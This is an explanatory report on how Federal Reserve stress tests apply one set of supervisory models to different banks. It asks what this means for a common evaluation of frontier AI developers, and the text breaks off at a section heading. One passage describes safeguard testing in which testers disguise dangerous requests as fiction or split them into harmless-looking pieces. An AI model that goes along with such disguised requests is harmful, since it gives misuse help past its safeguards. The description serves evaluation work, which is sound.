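# One Supervisory Model for Different Firms: Federal Reserve Stress Tests and a Common Evaluation for Frontier AI Developers

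## Background on bank stress tests and AI evaluations

A bank stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough capital left to go on lending. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, tests the country's largest banks this way. It writes a stress scenario, a path for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables over the next few years. It then projects each bank's losses and revenues in that scenario, using the same set of its own statistical models, called supervisory models, for every bank. In 2026 the Fed tested 32 banks against a recession in which unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent and share prices fall by 58 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

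The 32 banks are in different businesses, and some have objected to the common treatment. In 2020 Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, asked the Fed to reconsider its result because the supervisory models left out information about the quality of its mortgage loans. Citizens Financial, a regional bank, complained that the models did not account for agreements under which other parties share the losses on its retail loans. The Fed refused both requests. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (Glasserman and Li, 2023) recounts the exchange and the Fed's reason for refusing. The Fed builds its supervisory models at the level of the industry, estimating one set of parameters on data from many banks and applying that set to each. Two banks with the same portfolio therefore get the same result for it, a principle that Glasserman and Li call equal treatment. They also point out that most disputes about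 fairness involve complaints of discrimination, whereas these banks were asking to be treated differently.

Since 2009, the Federal Reserve has had to decide whether to apply one test to banks that differ, and what to do when a bank objects that the test does not fit it. Governments would face the same questions if they wanted to test every company that builds the most capable AI systems, since those companies also differ.

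### Bank capital and the CET1 ratio

Capital, in banking, does not mean a stock of cash. It is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and that the bank need not repay. Suppose that a bank holds $100 billion of assets and owes $92 billion to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $8 billion is its capital. Regulators compare this sum with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky asset counts for more than a safe one:

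| Asset | Amount ($ billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 70 | 100% | 70 |
| Home mortgages | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| US Treasury bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

The highest-quality capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of common shares and retained profits. If all of the bank's capital is CET1, its CET1 ratio is $8 billion divided by $80 billion of risk-weighted assets, or 10 percent. If a recession then causes the bank to lose $3 billion more on its business loans than it earns elsewhere, its assets shrink to $97 billion, its capital to $5 billion and its risk-weighted assets to $77 billion, and its CET1 ratio drops to about 6.5 percent. The shareholders bear this loss and the depositors lose nothing, because the bank still owns more than it owes. If the bank had started with only $2 billion of capital,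 the same recession would have made it insolvent.

A bank's owners may prefer to hold little capital, because borrowed money raises their return in good years, while depositors, the deposit insurer and the wider economy bear part of the damage if the bank fails. The law therefore sets a minimum. The Federal Reserve (2026) starts a large bank's CET1 requirement with a minimum of 4.5 percent, which is the same for all. It adds a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5 percent, which depends on how far the bank's ratio falls in the stress test. Banks whose failure would do most harm to the world's financial system also face a surcharge of at least 1 percent. The bank in the example would thus need at least 7 percent. It meets that requirement before the recession and misses it afterwards. The buffer is meant to be used in bad times, so a bank that runs it down may stay in business, though with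 limits on what it can pay its shareholders.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, American banks had much less capital relative to their assets than they do now. At the end of 2006, they had $486 billion of common equity and about $10.1 trillion of assets (Systemic Risk Centre, 2026), or less than 5 cents of equity for each dollar of assets. By the end of 2024, they had close to 9 cents.

### From an emergency measure to a capital rule

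By the autumn of 2008, investors could not tell which large banks would survive their mortgage losses, and the banks could not credibly tell them. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that investors therefore assumed the worst and drove down bank shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise the capital that would have reassured everyone. In 2009, the Treasury and the Fed improvised the first stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. Barr, a Fed governor, was at the Treasury at the time. The test covered all 19 US-owned bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with assets above $100 billion, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

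The procedure, which Bernanke (2009) described in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as the Fed's chairman, differed from today's. Each firm first submitted its own estimates of losses and earnings under two scenarios, the consensus forecast and a worse one. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks reviewing the portfolios, questioned the firms' managers and adjusted the estimates using their own judgment. Statistical models that supervisors could apply consistently across firms were only a supplement.

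The first stress test was a common test with a good deal of tailoring. Supervisors supplied common ranges for loss rates, such as 18 to 20 percent on credit cards and 3 to 4 percent on prime mortgages in the worse scenario. But a firm could depart from a range if it had evidence, and the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) acknowledged that industry-wide rates might miss important differences between firms. Supervisors' final estimates for the 19 firms together fell outside some of the ranges, with losses of 22.5 percent on credit cards, above the common range, and 8.5 percent on commercial real estate, where the range began at 9 percent.

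Supervisors concluded that the 19 firms could lose about $600 billion over two years. The implied loss rate on loans was 9.1 percent, higher than in any two-year period since 1920. Ten of the firms needed more common equity. Their shortfall was $185 billion as of the end of 2008, but it fell to $75 billion after supervisors counted asset sales, conversions and earnings from the following months. According to Barr, nine of the ten raised the money from private sources within the six months allowed.

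In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge attributes much of investors' trust in the results to the public money behind the test. Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to recapitalize any bank that failed to raise enough on its own. Regulators hesitate to publish bad news about a bank when they cannot contain the fallout. In 2009 they could, so they were free to be strict. Barr and Bernanke also stress the public backstop, though both took part in the rescue and are hardly neutral judges of it. The government was also guaranteeing bank debt and supporting credit markets during the same months, so nobody can say how much of the recovery the test itself produced. Judge's argument does not depend on the answer, because it concerns the tester's incentives, which would be much the same in any industry.

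Congress made the exercise permanent in 2010. Section 165(i) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, requires the Fed to test large bank holding companies every year and publish a summary of the results. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a 2012 rule put the statute into practice, and a 2018 law kept the yearly test for companies with at least $250 billion in assets but required only periodic tests of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The largest banks must also conduct their own stress tests with their own models. For the supervisory test, however, the Fed stopped using the banks' own estimates as its starting point. It took their data and projected most losses with models it had built itself. This gave it a view independent of the banks and left much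 less room for the case-by-case evidence used in 2009.

For some years the results fed into a wider review of each bank's capital plan, and the Fed could object to a plan because of the numbers or the quality of the bank's planning. A 2020 rule replaced this with the stress capital buffer, which uses a formula to turn the supervisory models' output into part of each bank's legal capital requirement. The statute required the tests but not this link, which the Fed chose to add. Banks had asked for something more predictable than the old review. Barr thinks in retrospect that the change had a drawback, because it narrowed the Fed's freedom to allow for a firm's unusual business model or risks. It also gave banks a stronger reason to fight over the details. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, and in September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the supervisory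 models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

### The banks in the test

Eight of the 32 banks in the 2026 test are subject to the capital surcharge for global systemically important banks. These eight and the other largest banks take the test every year. Smaller banks generally take it every other year, which is why only 22 banks took part in 2025. The banks differ more in type than in size. The table shows one bank of each main type, with figures from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026).

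| Type | Example | Main business | CET1 ratio, end of 2025 | Lowest ratio under stress | Share of loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bank | JPMorgan Chase | Deposits, lending of all kinds, trading | 14.6% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Investment bank | Goldman Sachs | Trading, underwriting, advice | 14.3% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Custody bank | State Street | Safekeeping of investors' securities | 11.6% | 10.8% | 3.8% |
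| Regional bank | Citizens | Loans to households and firms | 10.6% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| Card bank | Synchrony | Credit cards | 12.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| US subsidiary of a foreign bank | DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | Trading and services to large clients | 22.6% | 14.4% | 4.2% |

Loan losses alone are a poor guide to how far a bank's ratio falls. Synchrony loses a fifth of its loans in the scenario, but its ratio hardly changes because the Fed projects $25.5 billion of revenue after expenses and $16.7 billion of provisions for bad loans. Citizens has a loss rate less than a third as high, but its ratio drops by two points because its projected revenue of $6.0 billion does not cover its provisions of $8.9 billion. DB USA has small loan losses but the steepest fall in the table, because it has trading losses and no net revenue to offset them. The ratio at Charles Schwab, which is mainly a brokerage,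 rises under stress.

Each bank's results therefore depend on different parts of the Fed's modeling. An error in the supervisory model for credit cards would not affect State Street, which has no card loans, but could outweigh everything else in Synchrony's results. Projected loss rates also differ between banks within a single loan category. They range from 9.5 percent at American Express to 22.7 percent at Goldman Sachs on credit cards, and from 3.4 to 48.5 percent on business loans. The Fed attributes such gaps to the loan characteristics that banks report, but the banks dispute whether those data capture everything relevant about the loans.

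### Evaluations of AI systems

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. "AI system" here means the trained model together with the tools and safeguards around it. The distinction between model and system is needed because the two main kinds of test cover different parts of the system.

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, including dangerous tasks. Testers might build a replica of a company's computer network, instruct the system to break in, and record how far it gets without human help. They often switch off the safeguards for these tests because they can't measure ability if the system refuses. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the developer's protections prevent misuse or harmful behavior, which a system's capability doesn't determine. Testers might pose as users who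 want help growing a dangerous pathogen, disguise the request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and count how often the system gives them something useful.

The result of a capability evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a system's full ability. A system that fails at the break-in when given one plain instruction may succeed with better software tools, a hundred attempts or further training on similar tasks. Success shows that the system has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or used methods better suited to another developer's system.

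Government institutes and independent evaluators already test many frontier systems, mostly by arrangement with the developers. A common evaluation would go further by requiring every frontier AI developer to undergo the same capability or safety test. The developers may be as varied as the banks. Some keep their systems on their own servers, where they can monitor for misuse and block it, while others publish the trained model for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards. The Treasury could use the $700 billion to give a weak bank the capital it lacked, but a regulator who finds an AI system dangerous can only delay or restrict it, not supply the safety it lacks.

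### Accuracy, legitimacy and appeal

Three criteria apply to both kinds of test. The first is accuracy, or how close the result comes to what the regulator wants to know. For a bank, this is the loss it would suffer in a real recession of the given severity. Such recessions are rare, so the Fed can seldom check a projection against an outcome. An AI evaluation observes real behavior, but in an artificial setting, so the system may behave differently in use.

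The second is legitimacy, which means that the firms and the public have good reason to accept a result, even if they dislike it. Legal authority, published reasons and equal rules for all contribute to it. A test can be accurate without being legitimate, for instance if a regulator computes the right answer by a secret method. A test can also be legitimate but inaccurate, when everyone has agreed to a procedure that measures badly.

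The third criterion is whether a firm that believes its result is wrong can appeal to someone with the power to change it, and whether such appeals ever succeed. Appeals can improve accuracy, since a firm knows things about itself that the regulator does not. They can also reduce accuracy, because a bank has an incentive to report errors that raise its capital requirement but not errors that lower it. A regulator who corrects only the errors that firms complain about will therefore end up with a test that is too lenient.

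## How one supervisory model sets capital requirements for different banks

The Fed runs more than forty supervisory models, each for one kind of loan, trading position, revenue or expense, and combines their output into a projection of a bank's income and capital over nine quarters. In the 2026 test, the projection ran from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2028. A bank that appeals its stress test result has to show which step of this calculation went wrong.

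In October 2025, the Fed published documentation for the supervisory models it planned to use in 2026 and asked for comments. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* lists separate volumes on credit risk, market risk, operational risk, revenue and the aggregation of the results. But the Fed was still reviewing the comments when it ran the 2026 test, so it used the previous year's models with a few changes, as it had announced in February. Most of the equations behind the 2026 results are therefore in the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*, which describes the 2025 methodology.

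### The scenario and the banks' data

The Fed tests every bank against the same hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, output falls by 4.6 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent. The interest rate on three-month Treasury bills drops to 0.1 percent, and the extra yield that investors demand on medium-grade corporate bonds rises to 5.7 percentage points. The scenario also includes paths for unemployment, house prices and share prices. For some of its supervisory models, the Fed uses these national paths to derive local ones, such as paths for unemployment and house prices by state and county. Lenders with mortgages in different places can therefore face somewhat different conditions.

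Banks with large trading businesses face an additional component, the global market shock, a set of sudden changes in share prices, currencies, commodities, interest rates and credit securities. In 2025, it applied to the larger banks whose trading assets and liabilities totaled at least $50 billion or at least 10 percent of total assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework*. Banks with substantial trading or custody operations must also absorb the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most. In the 2026 results, only ten of the 32 banks have nonzero trading and counterparty losses after rounding.

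Each bank then supplies its data in two kinds of regulatory report. Its consolidated financial statements give totals for loans, securities, deposits, revenues and expenses. A second set of forms, the FR Y-14, includes data on individual loans. For a mortgage, the bank reports the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the type of interest rate and whether the borrower is behind on payments. For a corporate loan, it reports the borrower's industry and country, the bank's own credit rating of the borrower, any collateral, and how much the borrower has drawn.

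### The supervisory model for corporate loans

For most types of loan, the Fed calculates the loss in each quarter as a product of three quantities:

Loss = PD × LGD × EAD

The supervisory model for corporate loans estimates three quantities separately. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults in a given quarter. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the balance that the bank will fail to recover if that happens. The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount that the borrower will owe at the time of default.

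The Fed starts with the borrower's PD before the recession. If the borrower's shares trade on an exchange, the Fed uses a default probability specific to that company, which it derives from a model linking a company's value to its credit risk. For any other borrower, it uses the average for companies in the same industry, country and rating category. It then moves the PD through the scenario with an equation that it has fitted to past data, separately for each such group:

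Change in PD = f(change in economic variables)

The economic variables include unemployment, output growth and corporate bond yields. The 2025 methodology describes the function f by its inputs and does not give the coefficients. The starting LGD depends on the business line and on whether the loan is secured, and it then changes as the PD changes. For a credit line, the EAD includes part of the money that the borrower has not yet drawn, because companies in trouble tend to use their credit lines before they default:

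EAD = drawn balance + drawdown rate × (committed amount − drawn balance)

Suppose, in an invented example, that a company has drawn $6 million of a $10 million credit line and that the drawdown rate on the rest is 50 percent. The EAD is then $8 million. With a quarterly PD of 0.5 percent and an LGD of 40 percent, the expected loss before the recession is $16,000 a quarter. If the scenario raises the PD to 2 percent and the LGD to 45 percent, the expected loss becomes $72,000. The Fed repeats the calculation for each loan and each quarter to get a loss rate for the bank's corporate portfolio, then multiplies this rate by the portfolio's balance.

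Other loans have their own equations. In commercial real estate, the LGD depends directly on the property:

LGD = 1 − (value of the property ÷ committed balance), or zero if the property is worth more than the loan

If a building worth $10 million loses 39 percent of its value, $6.1 million remains. In a default, a bank that had lent $8 million against it would lose about 24 percent of the loan, and a bank that had lent $5 million would lose nothing. The Fed also subtracts a discount for the low prices that distressed properties fetch, which would worsen both figures. The same equation gives the more cautious lender a better result because its reported data show a smaller loan against the same building.

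### Revenue, trading losses and provisions

The Fed splits a bank's revenues and expenses into 23 components, such as interest on loans, investment banking fees and employees' pay. It projects 18 of them with regressions that express each component as a share of a related balance. For example, the Fed models interest income from loans as a share of total loans. That share depends on interest rates in the scenario, the proportion of credit card loans, the bank's own ratio over the past four quarters, and a bank fixed effect, which is a constant that captures what is specific to the bank. The Fed found no stable link between the economy and miscellaneous noninterest income and expenses, so it takes the median of the bank's last eight quarters and holds it constant throughout the recession.

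The revenue side is less uniform than the loan side, because a bank that has earned more on its loans in recent years will also earn more in the projection. For trading, investment banking fees, pay and some interest costs, the Fed estimates separate equations for a large and a small group of banks. For interest costs, it notes that trading liabilities average about 30 percent of the relevant balance in the large group and 5 percent in the small one, and that the two groups may respond differently to the same recession.

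The Federal Reserve uses another method for trading losses. Its *Market Risk Models* (2025) covers eight supervisory models, including those for securities, private equity, trading positions and the default of the largest counterparty. For trading positions, the Fed applies the global market shock to their market value and to their sensitivities, which measure how much a position gains or loses when, for example, an interest rate changes by a given amount. Many of these sensitivities come from the banks' internal models, which the Fed's policy on stress test modeling allows where the Fed has too little data, or no suitable supervisory model, to make its own estimate. The Fed books the trading losses in the first quarter of the projection because markets can collapse at any time.

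Loan losses reach a bank's income through provisions, the amounts that it sets aside for loans that it expects to go bad. The Federal Reserve's *Aggregation Models* (2025) gives the formula:

Provisions = loan losses this quarter + change in the allowance + adjustment

The allowance is the reserve a bank has built up from past provisions. The Fed sets it equal to projected loan losses over the following four quarters, so a nine-quarter test requires 13 quarters of projected losses. A bank enters the test with a much smaller allowance, suited to a healthy economy, and the adjustment spreads the difference evenly over the nine quarters. The Fed's own starting allowance cancels out in the nine-quarter sum, so total provisions equal the losses over those quarters, plus the allowance required at the end, minus the allowance the bank reported at the start.

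All the banks in the test have adopted a different accounting standard, under which they provide for losses over the whole life of a loan. The Fed still applies the four-quarter rule to all of them equally, because a lifetime calculation would need longer scenarios and more complicated supervisory models.

### The path of the CET1 ratio and the stress capital buffer

A bank's income before tax is its revenue minus expenses, provisions and other losses. The Fed applies a 21 percent tax rate to every bank and adds the after-tax income to the bank's capital each quarter. For some banks, mainly the largest, it also counts unrealized gains and losses on bonds they could sell. It does not deduct dividends on common shares at this stage.

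The other half of the ratio, risk-weighted assets, stays almost constant because the Fed assumes that each bank keeps its balance sheet the same size. A single bank could improve its ratio in a recession by lending less, but if every bank did this, businesses and households would lose access to credit and the recession would deepen. The Fed therefore does not let banks "shrink to health" in the test. This assumption is a policy choice, not a forecast, and has no estimated parameters, so the Fed does not test it against past recessions.

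The stress test projects each bank's CET1 ratio over nine quarters, and the capital requirement depends on the ratio's lowest point. A bank's ratio can fall by a large amount during this period even if the bank makes a profit over the whole of it. In the 2026 test, Goldman Sachs earns $17.1 billion before tax over the nine quarters, but its ratio drops from 14.3 to 11.4 percent before recovering to 16.5 percent.

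The Federal Reserve calculates the stress capital buffer from this fall and from the dividends that the bank plans to pay on its common shares over four quarters:

Stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio + (planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

If the sum is below 2.5 percent, the buffer is 2.5 percent. A bank that starts at 13.0 percent, falls to 10.1 percent and plans dividends worth 0.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets has a buffer of 13.0 − 10.1 + 0.4 = 3.3 percent. Adding the common minimum of 4.5 percent gives a requirement of 7.8 percent, before any surcharge for systemically important banks.

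Now suppose that the bank has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, including $100 billion of business loans, and that the Fed had projected a loss of 6 percent on these loans by the time the ratio reaches its lowest point. If a different estimate of the PD raises the loss rate to 7 percent, the bank loses another $1 billion. After tax, this costs it $790 million of capital, or about 0.2 percent of risk-weighted assets:

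| | Loss rate of 6% | Loss rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting CET1 ratio | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Planned dividends | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Requirement including the 4.5% minimum | 7.8% | 8.0% |

The bank must therefore hold about $800 million more capital, although neither the bank nor the scenario has changed. This example ignores the effect of the higher loss rate on the allowance, which would further increase the capital required. If the same loans belonged to a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, its buffer would rise by 0.4 points. For a bank whose ratio falls by 1 point and whose dividends come to 0.4 percent, the sum would rise from 1.4 to 1.6 percent, but the buffer would stay at the 2.5 percent minimum.

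### The seven modeling principles

The Fed could have designed nearly every one of these steps differently. The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) gives seven principles for such choices:

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The Fed relies on its own estimates as far as possible | Banks supply loan data, and the Fed projects the losses |
| Forward-looking projections | Past outcomes alone should not determine the result | Default probabilities change with the scenario |
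| Consistency and comparability | The same assumptions apply to all banks | All banks set aside provisions in the same way |
| Simplicity | The simpler of two comparable methods is better | Balance sheets stay the same size |
| Robustness and stability | Results should not swing for passing reasons | The adjustment to the allowance is spread over nine quarters |
| Conservatism | Among reasonable assumptions, the Fed prefers the one with larger losses | Standby letters of credit count as fully drawn |
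| Focus on severe stress | Supervisory models should work for bad recessions, not average years | Estimates of losses from fraud and lawsuits reflect how rare severe recessions are |

Accuracy is not itself one of the seven principles. Most of them can improve it, but conservatism is meant to raise projected losses, and consistency can require the Fed to ignore something it knows about a particular bank.

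The Federal Reserve's *Approach to Supervisory Model Development and Validation* also gives consistency as a reason for estimating the supervisory models at the industry level. The projected loss on a loan can be written as f(x, Z; θ), where x is the loan's reported characteristics, Z is the scenario and θ is the parameters. Z and θ are the same for every bank, so any difference between two banks' projected losses must come from x, the data they report.

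Using the same equation for every bank protects banks from favoritism and makes their results comparable, but it makes the choice of inputs, x, very important. The data also reflect the banks' own judgment. A corporate borrower's credit rating comes from the bank's internal rating system, and the Fed translates it into a standard scale. A bank that rates its borrowers too generously could therefore receive lower projected losses on those without traded shares.

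### What the common parameters leave out

The main variables in the supervisory models for corporate loans, commercial property and mortgages include no measure of a bank's management or culture. If a lender checks borrowers' incomes with unusual care or is quick to renegotiate with a company in difficulty, the benefit counts only as far as it shows up in data the bank reports, such as credit scores or missed payments. The Fed takes even less into account for some other loans. It applies one fixed loss rate to farm loans and another to loans for buying securities, so it projects the same percentage loss on farm loans whether the lender is careful or careless.

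Management and culture matter most obviously for operational losses, which come from fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The Fed averages two estimates of these losses. The first divides projected industry-wide losses among the banks by size, so an honest bank and a crooked one with equal assets get equal shares. The second gives weight to each bank's own record of losses, but uses industry data for rare, very large losses. Because a bank's record reflects its past conduct, the second estimate is slow to show that a bank has reformed or become reckless.

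Contract terms are harder to classify, because the Fed can add them to the data if they matter enough. The supervisory model for credit cards now includes an adjustment for agreements to share revenues and losses, which resemble those that Citizens Financial raised in 2020. In 2026 the Fed extended this adjustment to profit-sharing agreements. It also changed its projection of employees' pay to account for each bank's use of commissions and stock. In both cases, the Fed accommodated a difference between banks by adding a variable to a model it applies to all of them. This preserves equal treatment, but it only works for features that the Fed can define and measure across the industry, so a clause found in only one bank's contracts is unlikely to get its own variable.

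A bank might also benefit from leaving data out. Under the reporting instructions, banks leave an item blank if it does not apply to them, and the Fed converts these blanks to zeros, as its *Aggregation Models* documentation describes. A custody bank without credit cards therefore has a card balance of zero and no card losses. To catch loans missing from the detailed forms, the Fed compares the total in those forms with the total in the bank's financial statements. If the forms show $99.95 billion and the statements $100 billion, the Fed scales up the loan balances by a factor of about 1.0005 so that its loss projections cover all of the bank's lending. If the factor differs from 1 by more than 0.001, the Fed may require the bank to submit its reports again.

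### The results of the 2026 test

The 32 banks in the 2026 test had $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Over the nine quarters, the Fed projected that they would earn just enough to pay for their losses:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue after expenses | 719.0 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
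| Income before tax | 1.2 |

The Federal Reserve puts total losses at nearly $708 billion, counting loan losses rather than the somewhat larger provisions. The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter, a drop of about $200 billion in capital. It recovers to 12.7 percent by the end of the period. Every bank stays above the 4.5 percent minimum, though 17 of the 32 lose money over the period.

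The fall of 1.6 points was the smallest since at least 2020. It had been 1.8 points in 2025 and between 2.1 and 2.8 points in the five tests before that, although different banks take part from year to year. The fall was smaller in 2026 even though projected loan losses rose, because projected revenue also rose. Loan losses rose because the banks had lent more and because commercial property prices and corporate bond spreads worsened more in the scenario than the year before. Revenue rose because the banks had earned more interest in 2025, and the Fed's revenue equations carry recent performance forward into the recession. Interest rates also fell less in the scenario, which added to projected interest income. The projected capital ratios depend on banks keeping these gains in a recession, which is uncertain.

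At 20 of the banks, the ratio fell by less than 2.5 percentage points or rose. Unless such a bank plans large dividends, the formula would give it the minimum buffer, and its exact result would not affect its requirement. At First Citizens, a regional bank, the ratio fell from 11.2 to 6.7 percent, which would mean a buffer of at least 4.5 percent even if it paid no dividends.

None of these results changed a bank's buffer, however, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February 2026, four months before they came out, to keep the existing stress capital buffers from earlier tests until 2027. It was still collecting comments on the supervisory models and wanted to revise them in response before calculating new buffers. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected public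 feedback to improve the models' "transparency, effectiveness, and fairness." Starting with the 2028 test, the Fed will average results over two years, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

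## What equal treatment means when banks differ

The Fed applies the same parameters to every bank, but two banks with identical reported data may still lose different amounts in a recession. No single equation is then right for both, so the Fed has to choose a compromise. Glasserman and Li (*Management Science*, 2025) work out what that compromise should be. They argue that the obvious method, running one regression on all the banks' data, satisfies equal treatment in form but not in spirit, and they propose a method that is fairer but less accurate on average.

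### A loss equation for each bank

Suppose that each bank's losses follow an equation of its own:

Loss rate = a + b × x + error

The loss rate is the percentage of its loans that the bank loses in a period of stress. The input x is some feature of the loans, such as the percentage on which borrowers have fallen behind. The slope b is how many points the loss rate rises when x rises by one point, and the constant a is the part of the loss rate that does not depend on x. Glasserman and Li allow for many features and the economic variables in the scenario, but one feature is enough to show the problem. The regulator must choose one a and one b to use for every bank.

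Banks can differ in x, in the slope b or in the constant a. Differences in x are large but cause no difficulty, because any equation that contains x accounts for them. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Glasserman and Li note that customers with credit scores of 660 or lower owed 31 percent of Capital One's credit card balances, compared with less than 15 percent on Citigroup's own-brand cards. The slope might differ because one bank is better at collecting from weak borrowers, or because its weak borrowers are less weak than they look on paper. The constant captures any other lasting peculiarity of a bank, such as good management or bad computer systems.

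Consider two invented banks, to which the regulator gives equal weight:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss equation | 1 + 0.5x | 5 + 0.5x |
| Average x | 2 | 6 |
| Variance of x | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss rate | 2% | 8% |

The slope is the same at both banks, so each extra point of late loans adds half a point of losses at either one. But Bank B usually has more late loans, and it loses four points more than Bank A at any given level of late loans. If both banks have an x of 4, Bank A loses 3 percent and Bank B loses 7 percent. Equal treatment requires the same forecast for both. A forecast of 5 percent is two points too high for Bank A and two points too low for Bank B, and any other forecast is further off for one of them.

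### Two readings of the principle

On a narrow reading, equal treatment means only that the forecast does not use a bank's identity as an input. If g(x, s) is the forecast for bank s with loan features x, then g(x, s) must equal g(x, s′) for any two banks s and s′. Every equation that contains only loan features and the scenario meets this condition, regardless of how the regulator set the parameters.

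The broad reading also excludes proxies, meaning inputs that affect the forecast partly because they reveal which bank holds the loans. Glasserman and Li give the example of a bank with outdated computer systems and an unusually large number of loans to energy companies. The outdated systems lead it to monitor borrowers badly, so it suffers heavy losses in downturns. A regression without data on computer systems will attribute some of these losses to energy lending. It will then project higher losses for every other bank that lends to energy companies, even though the regulator never used any bank's name.

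Discrimination law makes a similar distinction. A lender that does not ask about race can still disadvantage one group if it relies on postcodes that are closely correlated with race. The law protects people from decisions based on race, but banks need no such protection. The Fed does not accept a bank's identity as legitimate evidence about its losses. Glasserman and Li treat each bank as a group, as the literature on algorithmic fairness treats people of one race or sex. The members of the group are the portfolios the bank might hold at different times, so the example gives each bank an average and a variance for x instead of a single value.

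### How pooling distorts the slope

The pooled model is the most direct way to build an industry-level model. The regulator puts all banks' observations together, ignores which bank each came from, and chooses the a and b that minimize the average squared forecast error. With one feature, the slope is:

Pooled slope = (C + average of w × b) ÷ (average of w)

C is the covariance between the banks' constants and their average values of x. It is positive if banks with riskier-looking loans also tend to have higher constants. The weight w for each bank is

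w = variance of x at the bank + m × (m − industry average of x)

where m is the bank's own average x. The average of w is the total variance of x across all observations.

In the example, Bank A's constant is two points below the average of 3, and its m is two points below the average of 4. Both of Bank B's values are two points above average, so C is 4. The weights are −3 for Bank A and 13 for Bank B, with an average of 5. The pooled slope is (4 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 1.3, although the true slope at both banks is 0.5. The pooled equation is −0.2 + 1.3x. Its forecasts at the banks' averages are quite good, 2.4 percent for Bank A and 7.6 percent for Bank B, but its estimate of the effect of an extra point of late loans is 2.6 times the true effect.

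The error comes entirely from C. Suppose late loans had no effect on losses, so that Bank A always lost 1 percent and Bank B always lost 5 percent. The pooled slope would still be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the regulator would be forecasting losses from a feature that predicts nothing within either bank. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group changes or reverses when the groups are combined.

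The pooled slope turns negative if the two banks exchange constants, so that Bank A, which has fewer late loans, loses 5 + 0.5x and Bank B loses 1 + 0.5x. C becomes −4 and the pooled slope becomes (−4 + 2.5) ÷ 5 = −0.3. A bank could then lower its projected losses by letting more of its borrowers fall behind. The pooled equation is now 6.2 − 0.3x, which gives 5.6 percent for Bank A and 4.4 percent for Bank B, against true averages of 6 and 4 percent. Both forecasts are off by 0.4 percentage points, the same as before, so the regulator would not notice the problem from the size of the errors.

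Pooling achieves this accuracy by using x to guess the bank. In the original example, the best linear estimate of the probability that a portfolio belongs to Bank B is 0.5 + 0.2 × (x − 4). When x is 6, the estimate is 90 percent. That portfolio would lose 4 percent at Bank A and 8 percent at Bank B, and weighting these losses by 10 and 90 percent gives the pooled forecast of 7.6 percent. Each extra point of x raises the estimated probability by 0.2, and belonging to Bank B adds four points of losses, so guessing the bank adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the true slope of 0.5. Glasserman and Li prove a general version of this result for any number of banks and features. They call this use of x misdirection of legitimate information, because the regulator may properly use x to measure the risk of the loans but not to identify the lender.

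A more flexible statistical method makes the problem worse. If x follows a normal distribution at each bank, the most accurate forecast from x alone is a curve. It gives almost exactly 2 percent at an x of 2 and 8 percent at an x of 6, because at those values it is nearly certain which bank holds the loans. The curve satisfies the narrow reading of equal treatment because it does not use the bank's name, but at the banks' averages it reproduces the separate forecasts that the principle was supposed to rule out.

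Pooling also makes one bank's result depend on other banks in odd ways. Bank A has a negative weight in the formula, so the pooled slope rises if the bank gets better at managing late loans. If Bank A's own slope falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the pooled slope rises from 1.3 to 1.36, because lower losses at the safe end of the industry make the fitted line steeper. With more than two banks, an improvement at one can raise the average forecast at another. Using their estimates for credit cards, Glasserman and Li calculate that a reduction in JPMorgan Chase's constant would raise the expected loss forecast for Citigroup.

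### Why demographic parity goes too far

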